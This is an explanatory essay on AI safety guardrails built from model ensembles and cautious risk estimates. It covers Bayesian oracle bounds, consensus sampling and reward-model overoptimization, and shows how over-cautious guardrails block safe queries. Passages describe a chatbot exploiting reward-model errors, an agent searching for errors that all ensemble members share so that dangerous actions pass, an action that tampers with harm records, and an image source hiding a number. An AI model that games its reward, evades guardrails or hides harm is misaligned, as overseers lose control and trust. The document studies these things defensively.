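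If nine of ten members agree and the tenth gives a higher estimate, the mean plus three standard deviations equals the highest estimate. The two rules differ more when the outlier is low. If nine members return 0.8% and one returns zero, the mean plus two standard deviations is 1.2%, which is higher than any member's estimate. Under this rule, a deviant member can therefore get an acceptable action blocked by understating its risk.

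### The cost in false alarms

Suppose each member wrongly raises an alarm on 2% of safe queries, independently of the others. Under the highest-estimate rule, ten members let a safe query through only if none of them raises an alarm:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

With ten members, the guardrail blocks about 18% of safe queries, and with 100 it would block 87%. A ten-member guardrail would block only 2% if each member raised false alarms on just 0.2% of safe queries. Requiring two alarms instead of one would lower the rate from 18% to 1.6%, but the guardrail would then let through hazards that only one member detects.

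Small errors also make the guardrail too cautious, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose the target probability of harm is 0.5% and the members' log-odds vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.69, or about a factor of two in the odds. The highest of ten estimates will then typically be around 1.4%, so the guardrail will usually block an action that a 1% limit should allow.

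Blocking a safe action can do harm. Bengio and colleagues assume in their 2026 safety argument that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and they note that settings where abstaining carries risk need a separate analysis. A medical system that withheld 18% of its sound advice would need such an analysis.

The benefit also depends on the members making independent errors. Adding members does not help when they all miss a hazard for the same reason, just as it does not help with a hidden goal that comes from the training recipe. The worst case is when members miss the same hazards but raise false alarms independently, because adding members then produces more false alarms without lowering the risk.

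### The most alarming theory that is still plausible

When the members are theories of the world, the highest estimate of harm can be a guaranteed upper bound on the true risk. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One of them has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. The average of their risk estimates can be lower than that person's estimate, but the highest cannot be.

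Real theories are not equally plausible, so the rule has to take their posterior probabilities into account. Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90%, 9% and 1%, and give an action a 0.1%, 2% and 50% chance of harm. The posterior average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0077

A guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues' first rule multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability, then uses the harm probability of the theory with the largest product. The products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.005, so the rule uses the third theory's harm probability, 50%.

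After enough data, the most cautious estimate of harm is provably never below the true theory's. The proof requires independent observations from one fixed distribution, a countable set of distinct theories, and a prior that gives the true theory some weight. It shows that the true theory eventually dominates the posterior, but not how much data this takes.

Their second rule allows the data to depend on earlier events. It uses the same top set as the imitation learner that asks for help, where a smaller α admits less probable theories. The risk estimate is the highest probability of harm given by any theory in that set. With α = 0.05, the set contains the first two theories and the estimate is 2%. With α = 0.005, it contains all three and the estimate is 50%.

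The learner's guarantee carries over. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the top set, so the estimate is never below the true theory's risk. This follows because, on average, one divided by the true theory's posterior does not rise as data arrive, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. Unless that happens, the posterior stays above α and the true theory stays in the top set.

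The bound requires a very small α when the true theory has a low prior. If that prior is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸. Any theory with a posterior above about 10⁻⁸ can then block an action.

The rule also helps when more data cannot distinguish between two theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records harm. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well. If an action would cause harm and tamper with the records to hide it, only the first theory predicts harm. An average could give that prediction too little weight, while a sufficiently cautious rule keeps both theories and uses the higher estimate.

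### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines how much each arm pays on average, and each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. Each payout also includes random noise. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most profitable arms are the most dangerous. The agent favours arms it expects to pay well and plays for up to 25 steps, stopping early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

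Over 10,000 episodes, the second rule with a small α prevented most explosions, but it rejected nearly every action, so the agent earned little reward. With α close to one, the rule used little more than the most probable theory, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first rule was about as conservative as the second with a small α, although its assumption of independent data did not hold.

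At strict limits, the posterior average was enough to prevent all explosions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious rules when the exact posterior is available and the prior is correct. With a 10% limit, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

### From theories to networks

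The guarantee for theories requires the true theory to be among the candidates. Similarly, using the highest estimate in an ensemble requires that, for each dangerous action, at least one member does not understate the risk. Different members can do this for different actions, because none has to be accurate on every question. Nothing in training, however, ensures that any member will estimate a particular risk high enough. If half of all training runs understate a risk, the chance that ten independent runs all do so is about 1 in 1,000. But if nearly all runs understate it, as with the daylight shortcut, ten members will usually all do so.

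The highest estimate across networks can also differ from the highest estimate across theories. In the three-theory example, ten perfect inference networks would all return the posterior average, 0.77%, so their highest estimate would be 0.77% and the guardrail would allow the action. The networks' estimates would match because there is no computational uncertainty, even though the theories give different probabilities of harm. To get the more cautious estimate of 2% or 50%, developers would have to query the networks for the probability of harm under each plausible theory.

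Taking the highest estimate of harm from any network under any plausible theory would combine both kinds of caution. This would raise more false alarms and still miss a theory that all the networks lack. In the early 2024 post, Bengio considered missing theories much more dangerous than spurious ones, since a spurious theory can only make this kind of guardrail too cautious.

### A pessimistic agent

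An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), builds the same caution into an agent's planning. The agent ranks models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until they cover a share β of the total. It then chooses the plan whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. If a human mentor seems likely to do much better than this plan, the agent may let the mentor act instead.

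The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, the agent's set of models includes a copy of the true model that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterward. Until then the two models fit the data equally well, so the copy's weight stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the copy is among the models the agent considers, and causing E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. If w is the true model's prior weight,

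P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (cw)

With c and w both at 1%, a 99% guarantee requires β = 99.9999%. The theorem holds even if nobody has thought of E or can define it, provided the agent's model class is rich enough to detect it. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would and asks for help less and less often.

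No one can run this agent in a complex environment, because it needs an exact posterior over a huge class of models. The proof also requires a model that predicts disaster for each possible new event. Ten trained networks are unlikely to include one, because training doesn't teach them to predict disaster for every new event. The agent also avoids new events that would be beneficial.

### Returning only what several models would produce

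When models write text or propose plans, there may be no harm estimate to compare. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead compare how probable each model considers an output. Their method takes k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe, and works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to that output.
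3. Accept the output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output fails, try again, and abstain after R failures.

Suppose there are three models, two of which are safe. If they assign probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 to an output, the method accepts it with probability 0.95. If the probabilities are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.9, the method accepts it with probability 0.003, because almost all of the output's probability comes from one model.

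The safety guarantee follows from the acceptance rule. The chance of drawing an output is the average of all k probabilities, which cancels the denominator in step 3. Each round therefore returns a given output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest values, which is at most the average over any s safe models. Adding up over unsafe outputs and R rounds gives

P(unsafe output) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

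Developers can use the method without knowing which models are safe or what counts as unsafe. But if even the safest models often produce unsafe outputs, the method can too.

The method also needs overlap, meaning that the safe models must give substantial probability to the same outputs. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues warn that overlap can be exponentially small for long texts, because two models rarely produce the same wording. Overlap is more likely for short answers, such as a guardrail's approval or rejection.

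A small test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit number in its images. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and the share of prompts on which it abstained fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. This was an easy case because the unsafe source gave its own image a probability of one and all others zero. A fault shared by all the models would not stand out in this way.

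A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes changes meant to make the algorithm abstain less often. In one version, after R failures the algorithm flips a coin and either abstains or returns one of the rejected outputs. The proof above does not cover these outputs because they failed the acceptance test.

### Reward models under optimization

Experiments on reward models have tested the effects of optimizing against an ensemble. A reward model is a network trained on human preferences to score a chatbot's answers. Developers then train the chatbot to get high scores, and past some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, because the chatbot exploits errors in the reward model. Researchers call this overoptimization.

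In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same pretrained model with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment. They compared the average of the five scores with two more cautious estimates, the lowest score and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The lowest reward score corresponds to the highest harm estimate.

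One optimization method was to generate up to 12,500 answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. When 25% of the preference labels were wrong, the average eventually led to worse answers, but neither cautious rule did. The ensembles improved the final result by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

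Coste and colleagues also measured how much the reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, optimizing the average increased the variance among the models by a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that the chatbot was exploiting individual models' errors. With the variance penalty, the variance increased by only about 20%. The penalty removed much of the reward for exploiting one model's errors, but it could not discourage errors that all five models shared.

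In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) looked for such errors. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those with different fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than single models. But even with separate pretraining, all the reward models had similar error patterns in some cases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this result. As an ensemble grows, the chatbot trained on its average approaches the best possible chatbot for the members' mean reward. If the members share a bias, the mean has it too, and adding members does not correct it.

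### Independence during training

Researchers have looked for substitutes for ensembles that take less computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites the extra memory and computation that reward ensembles need, and calls for an uncertainty estimate that any trained reward model could provide by itself. Results from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of past experience, suggest that saving computation in this way can hurt performance.

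In this setting, each network estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and learns partly from estimates for the next situation. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found in *Why So Pessimistic?* that many methods train every network in the ensemble on the same cautious target, the average of the ensemble's estimates minus their standard deviation. They proved that this shared target can make the final estimate too optimistic.

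Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each quantity before combining them can raise the final estimate. Suppose the estimate is A − 0.5B, where the standard deviations are 1 for A and 4 for B. Subtracting one standard deviation from each quantity first changes the estimate by −1 + 0.5 × 4 = +1. If each member instead calculates A − 0.5B from its own values, the ensemble can subtract the standard deviation of the results, which cannot raise the estimate. In 221 of 1,000 random simulations, the shared target raised at least one estimate.

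Ghasemipour and colleagues trained the ensemble members separately and applied caution only when choosing actions. On two datasets from a large maze, an ensemble of 64 separate networks scored 72.6 and 71.4, while a leading earlier method scored 39.6 and 47.5. Ensembles trained on shared targets failed completely on the hard mazes. Ensembles whose members shared most of their weights needed less compute but failed with most settings. This is a reason to train each inference network in an ensemble on its own targets and combine the estimates only at the end.

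### Why an optimizer finds the shared errors

An agent that proposes actions to a guardrail can exploit the guardrail's errors, just as a chatbot can exploit errors in the reward model it is trained on. Under the highest-estimate rule, a dangerous action gets through only if every member underestimates its risk. If only four of five members do, the action is still blocked, so the agent has to find an error that all five share.

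Suppose each of five members would approve one dangerous action in 1,000. Most of these errors are independent, but all five would approve the same one dangerous action in a million. If the agent submits dangerous actions at random, the ensemble approves one-thousandth as many of them as a single member would, but about ten will still have succeeded after ten million attempts. An agent that learns from each rejection could find such actions much sooner.

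The best-of-12,500 test of reward models would have found a one-in-a-million error on only about 1.2% of questions. Its good results therefore show that cautious rules withstand a moderate search, but they provide little evidence about a longer one. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper lists this as an open problem: how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

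### An error estimate for the guardrail

The 2026 Scientist AI design allows a safety margin around the network's estimate but does not specify how to calculate it. An explicit estimator of the error in the predicted deployment risk would let the guardrail's threshold adapt, but Bengio and colleagues leave this to future work.

The spread of an ensemble's estimates is a natural basis for a cautious estimate of harm. Developers could simulate problems with known answers and choose k so that the mean estimate plus k standard deviations is at least the known answer in 99% of cases. But the margin added to the mean would be smallest where the members agree, including where they all make the same error. It would therefore need a minimum size, based on measurements of how large these shared errors can be.

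Ordinary test questions would underestimate that minimum, because an optimizer searches for unusual questions. Developers could instead train an agent to fool the ensemble in a simulator with known answers. Coste and colleagues did something similar when they optimized against reward models and used a larger model to judge the results. This test would measure errors only on hazards in the simulator, and a stronger agent might find larger errors.

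To apply the formal guardrail rule, developers should first calculate the increase in log-odds for each member, as with averages, and then use the largest increase.

Small estimation errors matter more in long deployments because the total allowed increase in risk is divided among more answers. If increases in log-odds add up and developers allow a total of 0.5 over 1,000 released answers, each answer can add only 0.0005, or a relative change of 0.05% for a small risk. If the members' estimates of a harmless answer's effect vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest of ten will exceed this limit more than 99% of the time, and the guardrail will withhold almost every answer.
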